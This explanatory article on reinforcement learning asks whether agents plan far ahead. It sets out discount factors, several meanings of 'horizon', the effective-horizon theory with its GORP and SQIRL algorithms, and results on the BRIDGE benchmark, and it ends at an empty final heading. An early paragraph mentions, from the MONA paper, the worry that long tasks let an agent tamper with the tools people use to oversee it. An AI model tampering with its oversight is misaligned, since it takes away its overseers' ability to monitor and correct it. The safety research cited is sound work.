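# Do reinforcement learning agents plan far ahead or rely on short lookahead?

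## What it means for an agent to look ahead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that designers attach to whatever they want the agent to achieve, such as 1 for winning a game of chess or writing code that passes its tests. An action can bring reward long after the agent takes it. It is not obvious how far ahead successful agents look, or in what sense they "look", even though such delays seem to require looking far ahead.

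How far ahead agents plan matters for AI safety because some accounts of AI catastrophe assume a long-horizon consequentialist, an agent that chooses actions for their expected effects far in the future. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry about a nearer version of this problem, in which longer tasks give an agent more room to tamper with the tools people use to oversee it. Yet many tasks on which reinforcement learning succeeds need little search. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined 155 benchmark environments from video games and grid worlds. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could act optimally just by choosing the action that would lead to the most reward if every later action were random.

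An agent that needs very little search may still be steering towards distant outcomes, because the number of steps it works through before acting is separate from how far in the future those outcomes lie.

### States, actions and returns

A task unfolds in steps. At step $t$, the agent is in a state $S_t$ (such as a board position) and takes an action $A_t$. The environment then returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. An episode is one complete run of the task. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The simplest example is the random policy, which picks each available action with equal probability.

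The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible on average. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, while every reward in the episode counts in full when γ = 1. For tasks that never end, a γ below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite.

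Two averages of the return do most of the work in the theory. The value function gives the expected return from a state onwards under a given policy, and the Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s], \qquad q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s, a]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, and the bar means "given".

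The return at one step equals the next reward plus γ times the return at the step after. Taking averages on both sides links the two functions:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid s, a]$$

To rate an action, then, an agent needs only the next reward and the value of the next state. If these values are those of the best possible policy, an agent that looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest sum of the two acts optimally over the whole episode. A chess player who knew the true value of every position would not need to look more than one move ahead. Real agents must estimate these values from experience, and good estimates can be hard to get.

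### What the discount factor means in steps

A reward that comes k steps after the next one is multiplied by γᵏ. Over an endless future these weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which researchers often call the agent's horizon. The horizon is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), discounting suits a process that has a probability of 1−γ of stopping at any moment, like a robot that can break down. The horizon is then also the average number of steps before the breakdown.

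A half-life, the delay that halves a reward's weight, may be easier to picture. It equals log ½ / log γ, which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 693 for γ = 0.999. More generally, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives log ε / log γ, rounded up, as the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total weight.

| Discount factor γ | 1/(1−γ), in steps | Half-life, in steps | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
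|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

None of these numbers is a strict cutoff. With γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total discount weight lies beyond the first 100 steps, and a reward of 200 that is 500 steps away still outweighs a reward of 1 now.

A higher γ also doesn't always make an agent more willing to wait. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. The agent discounts the 50 too heavily when γ is below this range, and the later loss cancels too much of the gain when γ is above it.

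The best γ for training has to be found by experiment, and long tasks do not always need a high one. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, acted every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, convert γ into game time by multiplying 1/(1−γ) by the length of a step, so γ = 0.9993 corresponds to roughly 180 seconds. When they resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains tapered off. Samiei and colleagues, however, found that the best discount factors corresponded to only 16 and 32 steps in a small grid world where an agent had 5,000 steps to collect 40 items.

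Planning with a short horizon can even help an agent that is evaluated on a long one. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor used to score a policy from the one used in planning to find it. When the planner has to estimate how the environment works from limited data, planning with a smaller γ can produce a policy that scores better under the larger γ. The smaller γ reduces overfitting because fewer policies could come out as best, which leaves fewer ways for errors in the data to mislead the planner. In their experiments, which scored all policies with γ = 0.99, larger planning values of γ tended to do better as the amount of data grew.

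Nearly all frameworks for training language models by reinforcement learning set γ = 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), and many give a single reward at the end of the episode, such as a mark for a correct answer. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the same arrangement for language agents that act over many steps. The return from every step then equals the final reward. For these models 1/(1−γ) has no finite value, and the end of the episode bounds the horizon in training.

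### Six horizons

The discount factor bears on only one of the quantities that go by the name of horizon. Six of them matter for the question of foresight:

- Task length is the number of steps from the start of a task to its end. It is a property of the environment. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long-running language agents, likewise treat it as belonging to the task and not to any system that attempts it.
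- The training horizon is the span of time over which training credits later reward to an earlier action. It is a property of the training procedure, and it depends on γ and on where episodes end.
- Lookahead depth is the number of future steps an agent works through before it acts, by outside search, in written reasoning or inside its network. It is a property of the agent's computation.
- The goal horizon is how far in the future the outcomes lie that an agent's choices aim at. It is a property of behaviour, and it shows in what the agent gives up now for the sake of something later.
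- The effective horizon, in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, is roughly the search depth that a task demands when random rollouts (continuations of the task with random actions) supply the value of each end point. It is a property of the environment, rewards included.
- The task-completion time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. It is a property of behaviour, or more exactly of performance on a particular set of tasks.

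These names are easy to confuse, especially "effective horizon". Samiei and colleagues use it for 1/(1−γ), which is a training horizon in the terms above. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses it for the formula with ε, and Farquhar and colleagues describe training on immediate reward alone as having an effective horizon of one step. These three uses describe how an agent discounts, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues use the term for a measure of how hard an environment is to learn.

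The task-completion time horizon causes a different misunderstanding. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which estimates how long skilled people need for each task and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. The evaluation organisation METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the result is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. The time horizon also doesn't measure planning, because a model could finish a task that takes a person five hours by making one sensible local choice after another.

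An agent's training horizon can also differ from its goal horizon. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict only the next token (a word or fragment of a word) and still produce coherent paragraphs. Their method trains an agent on immediate reward alone, which is strictly myopic training, but an overseer adds to that reward an estimate of the action's later usefulness. The agent can then behave with foresight that came from the overseer's judgement rather than from observed later rewards.

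OpenAI Five's horizon could be given as anything from two seconds to 45 minutes, depending on what is measured. A game lasted about 20,000 steps, or 45 minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives the agent's discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, which means a training horizon of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes of play. The training algorithm, however, traced errors back through only 16 steps of the network's memory, about 2.1 seconds. During play, the network took in the current observation and put out an action, with no outside search. The researchers also trained small additional networks to read the agent's internal memory and predict which buildings its team would attack. They found signs of such plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead, or 225 to 675 steps. This shows that the memory held information about coming events, but not that the network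 worked through the steps in between.

### Left or right

A small example illustrates the difference between lookahead depth and goal horizon. An agent at a fork can go left or right. Going left gives an immediate reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right gives nothing at first, then a reward of 10 after nine further steps. At the fork, the later reward is worth 10γ⁹, which is about 9.1 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.4 with γ = 0.7. An agent that maximises its return therefore goes right with γ = 0.99 and left with γ = 0.7. The choice flips at a γ of about 0.77, where 1/(1−γ) is only 4.4 steps, less than half the distance to the reward.

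With γ still at 0.99, an agent that searches one step and has an accurate value function goes right. That step brings no reward but leads to a state worth 10 × 0.99⁸, or about 9.2. Discounting by one more step gives 9.1, compared with 1 for going left. An agent that searches two steps and has no value function counts everything beyond the second step as zero. It finds a reward of 1 on the left and nothing on the right, so it goes left, which is the worse choice even though it searched deeper. To find the 10 by search alone, it would have to search ten steps deep, which would mean checking 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences if every step offered two actions.

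The opposite combination, short-sighted goals with a long lookahead, is also possible. An agent with γ = 0.7 that searches all ten steps finds the reward of 10, discounts it to 0.4 and goes left. The two-step searcher also goes left, so an observer could not distinguish the two agents from that choice alone. Changing the payoffs would distinguish them, because the ten-step searcher turns right once the distant reward exceeds about 25, while the two-step searcher goes left however large that reward becomes.

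Shallow search and short-sighted goals are therefore different, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The agent that searches a single step does almost no computation at the fork, but it still passes up a sure reward for a larger one nine steps later because its value function already reflects the later reward of 10.

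## How random trials can reveal the best action

An agent with an accurate value function does not need to search deeply, but an untrained agent does not have one. Most learning algorithms start by acting at random, which in theory is a very poor way to learn a long task. Laidlaw and colleagues offer an explanation of why it often works. If an agent makes a move and then acts at random, the average result can show whether the move was good, even when the reward comes much later.

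### Why random exploration should fail

A task with T steps and A possible actions at each step allows Aᵀ different action sequences. Suppose one of them brings a reward of 1 and all the others bring 0, as with a combination lock. A failed attempt then rules out a single sequence and gives no information about the rest. For an even chance of finding the right one, the agent has to try about half of them, at T steps per attempt:

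$$N \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, T A^T$$

Here N is the sample complexity, which Laidlaw and colleagues define as the number of steps of experience an algorithm needs for at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. They prove that exhaustive search never needs more than N steps, and that every algorithm needs practically as many on some task. For a task with 4 actions and 50 steps, N is about 3 × 10³¹. The proof applies to deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

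One solution is to explore deliberately. The R-MAX algorithm assumes that every untried action brings the highest possible reward, which steers the agent towards actions it has not tried. In a deterministic task with S states, it needs at most S × A × T steps. This helps little when S is huge, and in the combination lock, where every sequence of actions leads to a new state, S grows in proportion to Aᵀ. Deliberate exploration also can't explain existing successes, because the most common algorithms explore at random. Two of these are PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, and DQN, which learns a Q-function. Both use neural networks and solve many tasks for which the worst-case figure is extremely large.

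### Greedy Over Random Policy

To find out what makes a task easy for random exploration, Laidlaw and colleagues designed an algorithm simple enough to analyse exactly. They call it Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It has two settings: k, the number of actions it tries in every combination, and m, the number of random rollouts it spends on each combination. GORP builds a plan one action at a time:

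1. Start at the first step of the episode with an empty plan.
2. List all Aᵏ possible sequences of k actions.
3. For each sequence, play m episodes. In every episode, take the actions already in the plan, then the k actions of the sequence, then random actions until the episode ends.
4. For each sequence, average the total reward that followed the current step over the m episodes.
5. Find the sequence with the highest average, add its first action to the plan and discard the rest of the sequence.
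6. Move on to the next step and repeat from line 2 until the plan covers all T steps.

The agent has no access to the environment's rules, so it cannot simulate a continuation from the middle of an episode. It has to replay its plan from the beginning each time, which always leads back to the same state because the environment is deterministic. GORP uses the random actions only to evaluate a sequence, then discards them. It also discards all but the first action of the best sequence, because the next round can choose the following action with a search that reaches one step further.

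In the simplest version, k = 1, and GORP compares the available actions by the average return from random play after each one. These averages estimate the random policy's Q-function. The idea of judging a move by random continuations is much older, and programs for backgammon and Go used rollouts effectively before deep reinforcement learning. GORP applies the idea to an agent that has to learn by acting, without a simulator it can set to any position.

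### How many actions to choose before acting at random

Whether k = 1 is enough depends on how random play affects the reward. In the fork from the previous section, going left brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while going right can bring 10 after nine more steps. If every path on the right leads to the 10 and there is no discounting, each random rollout on that side returns 10, so GORP turns right after trying each branch once.

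Now suppose that each of the nine further steps offers two actions and that only one sequence of them leads to the 10. A random rollout finds it with a probability of 1 in 512, so the right branch averages about 0.02 and the left branch looks far better. More rollouts would only make that average more precise, and the agent would still turn left. A larger k helps. With k = 7, GORP tries every combination of the turn and the next six moves, then chooses the last three moves at random. The best sequence then averages 10/8 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 on the left. With k = 6 it averages only 0.625, so the agent still turns left.

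A definition captures this. Let Q¹ be the Q-function of the random policy, and let each round of an operation called Q-value iteration produce the next function in a series:

$$Q^{i+1}_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^{i}_{t+1}(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Q¹ is the value of an action if all later actions are random. Q² is its value if the agent chooses the next action well and then acts randomly, and Qᵏ is its value if the agent chooses the next k − 1 actions well and then acts randomly. Laidlaw and colleagues call a task *k-QVI-solvable* if every policy that always takes an action with the highest Qᵏ is optimal. The fork with a single path to the 10 is 7-QVI-solvable but not k-QVI-solvable for any smaller k.

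With enough rollouts, the best average that GORP finds for each first action approaches that action's Qᵏ. GORP can therefore solve any k-QVI-solvable task if it uses that k and a large enough m. About two-thirds of the 155 benchmark environments are 1-QVI-solvable.

Nothing guarantees that k is small. For any length T, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 on the last step, while a different first action earns ¾ immediately and nothing later. If the search stops before the last step, it leaves at least one action to chance, which cuts the average reward for starting the right sequence to ½ or less. The method therefore chooses the ¾ reward until k = T. It can fail this way when an immediate reward is slightly smaller than a later one that requires an exact sequence of actions.

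### The effective horizon

The cost of GORP follows from its loops. It makes T decisions, compares Aᵏ sequences for each, plays m episodes per sequence, and takes T steps per episode. That makes T²Aᵏm steps in total. Because m can also be written as a power of A, the total equals

$$T^2 A^{k} m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

The exponent k + log_A m takes the place that T had in the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues turn it into their measure of difficulty. Let m_k be the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP, searching k steps, returns an optimal policy at least half the time. Then

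$$H_k = k + \log_A m_k, \qquad H = \min_k H_k$$

and H is the *effective horizon*. If no number of rollouts suffices for some k, H_k is infinite for that k. With the best settings, GORP's sample complexity is exactly T²Aᴴ.

Suppose a task has 4 actions and 50 steps, and that GORP does best with k = 1 and m = 64. Since 64 = 4³, the effective horizon is 1 + 3 = 4. The agent needs 50² × 4⁴ = 640,000 steps of experience, because it makes 50 decisions and, for each one, compares 4 actions by running 64 episodes of 50 steps per action. In the worst case, a task of this size takes about 3 × 10³¹ steps.

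The agent in this example tries every option for only one step, even though the effective horizon is 4. The other 3 units account for the 64 rollouts. A task that required k = 4 and a single rollout per sequence would have the same H. The same 64 rollouts would add 6 to H in a game with 2 actions but only about 1.4 in a game with 18, so Aᴴ is a better basis than H alone for comparing tasks with different numbers of actions.

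In general, even a cleverer algorithm can't avoid needing a number of steps that grows exponentially with H. For any algorithm and any H up to T, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task with an effective horizon of at most H on which the algorithm needs on the order of T²Aᴴ/H steps. The task gives a reward of 1 for every correct run of H actions, so it is like a series of short combination locks.

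### Why the gap between actions matters

GORP needs more rollouts when the best action is only slightly better than the alternatives. The gap at a state, Δᵏ(s), is the difference between the highest Qᵏ and the next-highest value. If random play averages 5.0 after the best action and 4.9 after the next-best, a small sample can easily reverse their order. The typical error of an average over m rollouts shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so a gap half as large requires four times as many rollouts. In a task with 4 actions, quadrupling the rollouts adds exactly 1 to the effective horizon.

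For tasks that are k-QVI-solvable and have no negative rewards, this reasoning leads to an upper bound:

$$H_k \le k + \max_{t,s,a} \log_A \frac{Q^k_t(s,a)\, V^*_t(s)}{\Delta^k_t(s)^2} + \log_A\!\big(6 \ln (2TA^k)\big)$$

V* is the value function of the best possible policy, and the maximum is taken over the states that some optimal policy visits. The product QᵏV* limits how much the returns of single rollouts can vary, and more variation means more rollouts are needed. The last term is a safety margin, included because GORP makes T decisions, each among Aᵏ action sequences, and one unlucky average could spoil the plan. For 4 actions, 50 steps and k = 1, the margin is about 2.6.

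Laidlaw and colleagues connect GORP to commonly used algorithms through two intermediate ones. PG-GORP estimates how the return changes with the probability of each action, as PPO's family of methods does, and FQI-GORP fits a Q-function to recorded experience, as DQN does. Both need a number of steps that grows as T² times A raised to the bound above, up to small factors, provided that they explore uniformly at random (and, for PG-GORP, that the task is 1-QVI-solvable). This similarity makes it plausible that the effective horizon also governs PPO and DQN. However, the bounds do not cover PPO and DQN, which, unlike the two intermediate algorithms, do not settle one time step completely before moving to the next.

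### Four examples

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the bound to three artificial tasks and part of a video game. The first task, a combination lock, is 1-QVI-solvable because random play has some chance of success after the correct first action and none after a wrong one. That chance is only 1/Aᵀ⁻¹, which is also the gap in value between the correct action and the others. With these values, the bound gives an effective horizon of about T, apart from small terms. Random rollouts can therefore identify the right action, but the agent would need an enormous number of them to see one succeed.

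The dense-reward task also has a single correct sequence, but each correct action earns an immediate reward of 1, and the rewards stop at the first mistake. Under random play, the correct first action is worth between 1 and 2 and a wrong one is worth 0, so the gap is at least 1. The bound on the effective horizon is roughly 1 + log_A T. With all constants included, it is 6.9 for 4 actions and 50 steps, and only 9.4 for 1,000 steps. The true effective horizon is even lower, at 1, because every rollout after a correct first action returns at least 1 and every rollout after a mistake returns 0, so one rollout per action is always enough to identify the correct one.

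In the delayed-reward task, the agent earns the same rewards but receives all of them at the end of the episode. The effective horizon stays as small as before.

The last example is Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The game has three actions and is cut off after 50 steps (25 seconds at two actions per second). This task is also 1-QVI-solvable, and the bound gives H ≤ 10.2, which a more laborious calculation lowers to 8.1. The worst case for a task of this size is about 2 × 10²⁵ steps, but PPO and DQN each solve it in fewer than 1.5 million.

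| Task | When the reward comes | Effective horizon | Effective planning window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | At the end | About T | T |
| Dense rewards | After each correct action | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed rewards | At the end | 1 | T |
| Freeway, first 50 steps | After crossing the road | At most 8.1 | 44 |

The right-hand column gives an older kind of measure, the *effective planning window*. It is the smallest number of steps W such that an agent acts optimally if it considers all sequences of W actions and ignores every reward after them. Like the effective horizon, it gives a bound on the experience needed, in this case T²Aᵂ. Unlike a planner with this window, GORP continues each sequence with random actions and counts the rewards they bring.

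### A small effective horizon with all the reward at the end

The delayed-reward task is the most relevant to foresight. Suppose it has 1,000 steps. At the first step, GORP tries each action once and finishes each episode with random actions. A rollout whose first action is correct and second is wrong still receives a reward of 1 at step 1,000, while a rollout whose first action is wrong receives nothing. GORP therefore picks the right action after one trial of each, based on a reward 999 steps ahead.

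At later steps, every rollout's total also includes reward the agent has earned but not yet received. This amount is the same for every action being compared, so it doesn't affect the choice. Discounting wouldn't change the choice either, because all the reward arrives at the same time and every total would shrink by the same factor. Given the same random actions, GORP makes the same choices whether rewards arrive immediately or at the end.

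By contrast, a planner that ignores everything beyond its window cannot distinguish between the first actions until the window reaches step 1,000. If there are four actions, it then has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to try. Delay alone therefore makes a problem count as harder when difficulty is measured by the planning window, but not when it is measured by the effective horizon.

A small effective horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent ignores distant rewards. In this task, the effective horizon is 1 and only one step is searched exhaustively, but the goal horizon spans the whole episode.

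The combination lock is hard because it gives no partial credit, not because its reward is delayed. The delayed-reward task also gives its reward only at the end, but its effective horizon is 1, while the lock's is near T. In the delayed-reward task, the final reward grows with the number of correct actions before the first mistake, so a correct first action raises the reward even if random actions follow it. In the lock, a single later mistake removes that benefit. Random trials can reveal the value of an early action only if its effect on the final reward usually survives the random actions in between.

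The effective horizon can be longer than the planning window an agent needs. In the first 100 steps of Pong, a planning window of 25 steps is enough, but acting greedily on Qᵏ becomes optimal only at k = 42, so the effective horizon is at least 42. Counting the rewards from random play can mislead an agent that would do better to ignore them.

### Tasks with a right answer

In many tasks, the agent receives 1 if it reaches a goal and 0 if it doesn't. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that every deterministic task of this kind is 1-QVI-solvable. If success is still possible after an action, acting randomly from then on has some chance of succeeding, so the action's Q¹ is above zero; otherwise its Q¹ is zero. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q¹ will therefore never make success impossible while it can still succeed.

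This result removes the need for deeper search but not the need for rollouts. Let p be the smallest chance that random play reaches the goal after an action that still permits it. Then

$$H \le 1 + \log_A \frac{\ln(2T)}{p}$$

In one small grid world, an agent that can turn left, turn right or go forward has 100 steps to reach a target square in an empty 5 × 5 grid. Here p is about 1 in 729, and the formula gives an upper limit of 8.5 on the effective horizon. A tighter calculation puts it below 1.64. For the combination lock, p is 1/Aᵀ⁻¹ and the formula again gives roughly T.

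Mathematical reasoning by language models also fits this description, because each token is an action and a checker marks the final answer right or wrong. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove that the token with the highest Q-value under a uniformly random policy is always a best choice. This Q-value is the probability of reaching a correct answer if all later tokens are chosen at random. They illustrate the theorem with three-letter strings drawn from A to D, four of which earn a reward. Choosing the letter with the highest Q-value at each step produces one of those four. Their proof relies on the fact that no two sequences of tokens lead to the same state, but the earlier result for goal tasks does not need this property.

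The theorem assumes that the agent knows the random policy's Q-values, but for language these are almost impossible to estimate from truly random text. If the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens and only one string of ten tokens were correct, random typing would produce it about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. The task would be 1-QVI-solvable, but learning it from random samples would be impractical. He et al. therefore start with a pretrained language model and use its parameters to represent the Q-function, so that the model's prior knowledge guides the agent through the space of tokens.

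GORP can use prior knowledge in a similar way. Its rollouts can follow any exploration policy instead of the random one, such as one trained on recordings of human players. If that policy succeeds more often than random play, p rises and the effective horizon falls. The effective horizon therefore depends on both the environment and the starting policy, so a task that is hard for an untrained agent can be easy for one that starts with a useful policy.

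### When the environment involves chance

GORP needs a deterministic environment because it returns to the same state by replaying its plan, and because it produces a fixed list of actions. If the environment involves chance, the same actions lead to different states, and the agent may never see the same state twice. A fixed list also fails, because a good choice depends on where the agent has ended up. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to such cases.

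Q-value iteration needs only a small change. It now averages over the states that could follow:

$$Q^{i+1}_t(s,a) = R_t(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^{i}_{t+1}(s',a')\Big]$$

The maximum stands inside the average because the agent sees which state it has reached before it chooses its next action. The definition of k-QVI-solvability carries over unchanged. The authors scale rewards so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1, and they define the *k-gap*, Δ_k, as the smallest difference between the best and second-best Qᵏ at any step and in any state. The *stochastic effective horizon* is then

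$$\bar H_k = k + \log_A \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}, \qquad \bar H = \min_k \bar H_k$$

with H̄_k infinite when the task is not k-QVI-solvable. In a task with 4 actions that is 1-QVI-solvable with a 1-gap of ⅛, H̄₁ is 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. The original definition counts the rollouts that one particular algorithm requires, while the new one refers only to properties of the environment. In deterministic tasks, it is an upper limit on the original effective horizon, apart from a small logarithmic term.

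The stochastic effective horizon leads to the same conclusion about the artificial tasks. In the dense-reward task, the scaling reduces each reward to 1/T, so the 1-gap is 1/T and H̄₁ is 1 + 2 log_A T. H̄₁ stays the same if all the reward comes at the end. For the combination lock, the stochastic effective horizon is T.

To show that agents can learn efficiently when H̄ is small, Laidlaw and colleagues devised an algorithm called SQIRL, short for *shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning*. Like GORP, it settles one time step after another. For step i it proceeds as follows:

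1. Play m episodes. Use the policies already learned for the steps before i, and act at random from step i to the end.
2. Look at step i + k − 1 of every episode. Train a function, such as a neural network, to predict the total remaining reward from the state and action at that step. The result is an estimate of Q¹.
3. Go back one step. For each episode, add the reward received there to the highest value that the previous function predicts for the next state, and train a new function to predict this sum. The result is an estimate of Q².
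4. Repeat line 3 until step i, which yields an estimate of Qᵏ.
5. Fix the policy for step i: in any state, take the action with the highest estimated Qᵏ. Then go on to step i + 1.

Line 2 uses regression, the standard technique for predicting a number from examples, where GORP averages over repeated visits to one state. Regression estimates the average outcome for each state and action by pooling information from similar cases, so the agent can rate an action in a state it has never visited. Lines 3 and 4, known as *fitted Q-iteration*, replace GORP's comparison of complete k-action sequences, which makes little sense when the second action should depend on how the first turned out. With k = 1, the algorithm skips these lines and consists of random play and one regression per time step.

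SQIRL separates exploration from learning. In PPO or DQN, what the network has learned affects which actions the agent tries, and these determine what the network learns next, so errors are hard to trace. SQIRL always explores with uniformly random actions and never revises the policy for an earlier step. The states at step i therefore come from a fixed distribution, and the regression only has to generalise to new examples from that distribution, which neural networks usually do well.

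Under this assumption, SQIRL finds a policy within ε of the best possible return, with high probability, after a number of steps of the order

$$\frac{k\,T^3\,\alpha^{2(k-1)}\,A^{\bar H_k}\,D}{\epsilon}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. D grows with the complexity of the functions that the regression can learn, and α measures how much an error can grow each time the algorithm steps back in line 3. For neural networks, the authors can guarantee only that α² is about 5, so every extra step of iteration could multiply the cost by five on top of the usual factor of A. This is affordable when k is small, and in their experiments k never exceeded 5. The cost still rises exponentially with the effective horizon alone, and the length of the episode enters only as T³. On benchmark games with added chance, SQIRL solves many tasks that defeat GORP.

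"Shallow" in the algorithm's name refers to the k − 1 rounds of fitted Q-iteration. The rewards can still be far away, because the regression in line 2 predicts the total reward up to the end of the episode. In the delayed-reward task, SQIRL with k = 1 would learn its first action from rewards that arrive on the last step, just as GORP does.

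## How well the effective horizon predicts success on benchmarks

The effective-horizon bounds do not cover PPO and DQN, so only experiments can show whether the effective horizon also predicts how well these two algorithms learn. Such a test requires the random policy's exact Q-function, which can't be computed without a complete map of the task. For many popular benchmarks, researchers did not know the number of states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built BRIDGE, a dataset that records every state, action and reward of 155 tasks.

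### The BRIDGE dataset

BRIDGE contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (games with computer-generated levels) and 33 grid worlds from MiniGrid, where an agent crosses rooms, picks up keys and opens doors. All are deterministic, and each has 3 to 18 actions and from tens to tens of millions of states.

To map a task, a program repeatedly put the game into a known state, tried a new action, and recorded the reward and the next state, until no untried actions remained. The researchers left out any version with more than 100 million states and shortened episodes to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the number of states manageable. In most Atari games, the agent acts only twice per second so that each step covers more of the game, but episodes at that rate still last only 5 to 100 seconds.

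They then trained PPO and DQN on each task for up to 5 million steps. PPO runs its current policy, then somewhat raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. DQN trains a network on stored experience to predict Q-values. It takes either the action with the highest prediction or a random one, and random actions become less frequent during training. An algorithm counted as solving a task if it reached the highest possible return. PPO solved 95 tasks, DQN solved 117, and at least one of them solved 119.

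### Is one step enough?

Of the 155 tasks, 104 are 1-QVI-solvable, so a greedy choice on the random policy's Q-values is always optimal. PPO solved 77% of them but only 29% of the others:

| | PPO solves the task | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice on random-policy values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy choice on random-policy values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

In the 15 tasks that PPO solved without this property, a slightly deeper search was usually enough, with k mostly between 2 and 7.

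The figure of 104 is less surprising given that many of these tasks are 1-QVI-solvable by definition. All 33 MiniGrid tasks and 23 of the Procgen levels give a single reward for reaching a goal, and every deterministic task of that kind has this property. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves that, in a row of five squares with one rewarded goal, the random policy's values never rise from one end of the row to the other. Random play is more likely to reach the goal from nearby, so a greedy agent can follow the values toward it.

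Without these 56 goal tasks, the property holds in 48 of the remaining 99, or about half. It predicts PPO's success better among those 99, where PPO solved 42 of the 48 tasks with the property and 15 of the 51 without it. PPO also failed on 18 of the goal tasks, and in all 18 the average return of random play rounds to zero. Estimating the random policy's values in these tasks would take a huge number of rollouts, and the effective horizon depends on that number as well as on k.

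### Predicted and actual learning times

For a task with T steps and A actions, an effective horizon of H predicts T²Aᴴ training steps. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this prediction with the worst case and with bounds based on the effective planning window, deliberate exploration with R-MAX, and the covering length, which measures how long random play takes to try every action in every state.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation (PPO / DQN) | Median error factor (PPO / DQN) | AUROC (PPO / DQN) |
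|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 72 billion / 55 billion | 0.57 / 0.67 |
| Covering length | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 million / 3.9 million | 0.78 / 0.86 |
| Planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| Deliberate exploration | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 0.68 / 0.67 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |

The rank correlation measures how well a prediction orders the solved tasks from fastest to slowest, with 1 for a perfect ordering. The error factor is the larger of the predicted and actual numbers of steps divided by the smaller. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task is predicted to take fewer steps than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

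The effective horizon does best on every measure except the error factor, which is lower for deliberate exploration. Deliberate exploration's predictions are about the right size but barely track which tasks take longer to learn. For comparison, DQN's actual learning times have a rank correlation of 0.77 with PPO's, so the effective horizon predicts the relative difficulty of tasks for PPO about as well as another deep learning algorithm's results do. It is much worse at predicting absolute learning times. DQN's times are typically within a factor of 2.3 of PPO's, while the effective horizon's error factor is 31, so if the prediction is 1 million steps, the actual number could easily be 50,000 or 20 million.

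The effective horizon's advantage over older measures is also smaller for DQN than for PPO. With the best possible cutoff for each measure, the effective horizon correctly sorted 86% of tasks into those DQN solves and those it doesn't. The covering length and the planning window were each right for 85% of tasks, and always guessing success would be right for 75%. For PPO, the effective horizon was again right for 86%, compared with 75% for the planning window and 61% for always guessing success.

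### Changing the reward or the starting policy

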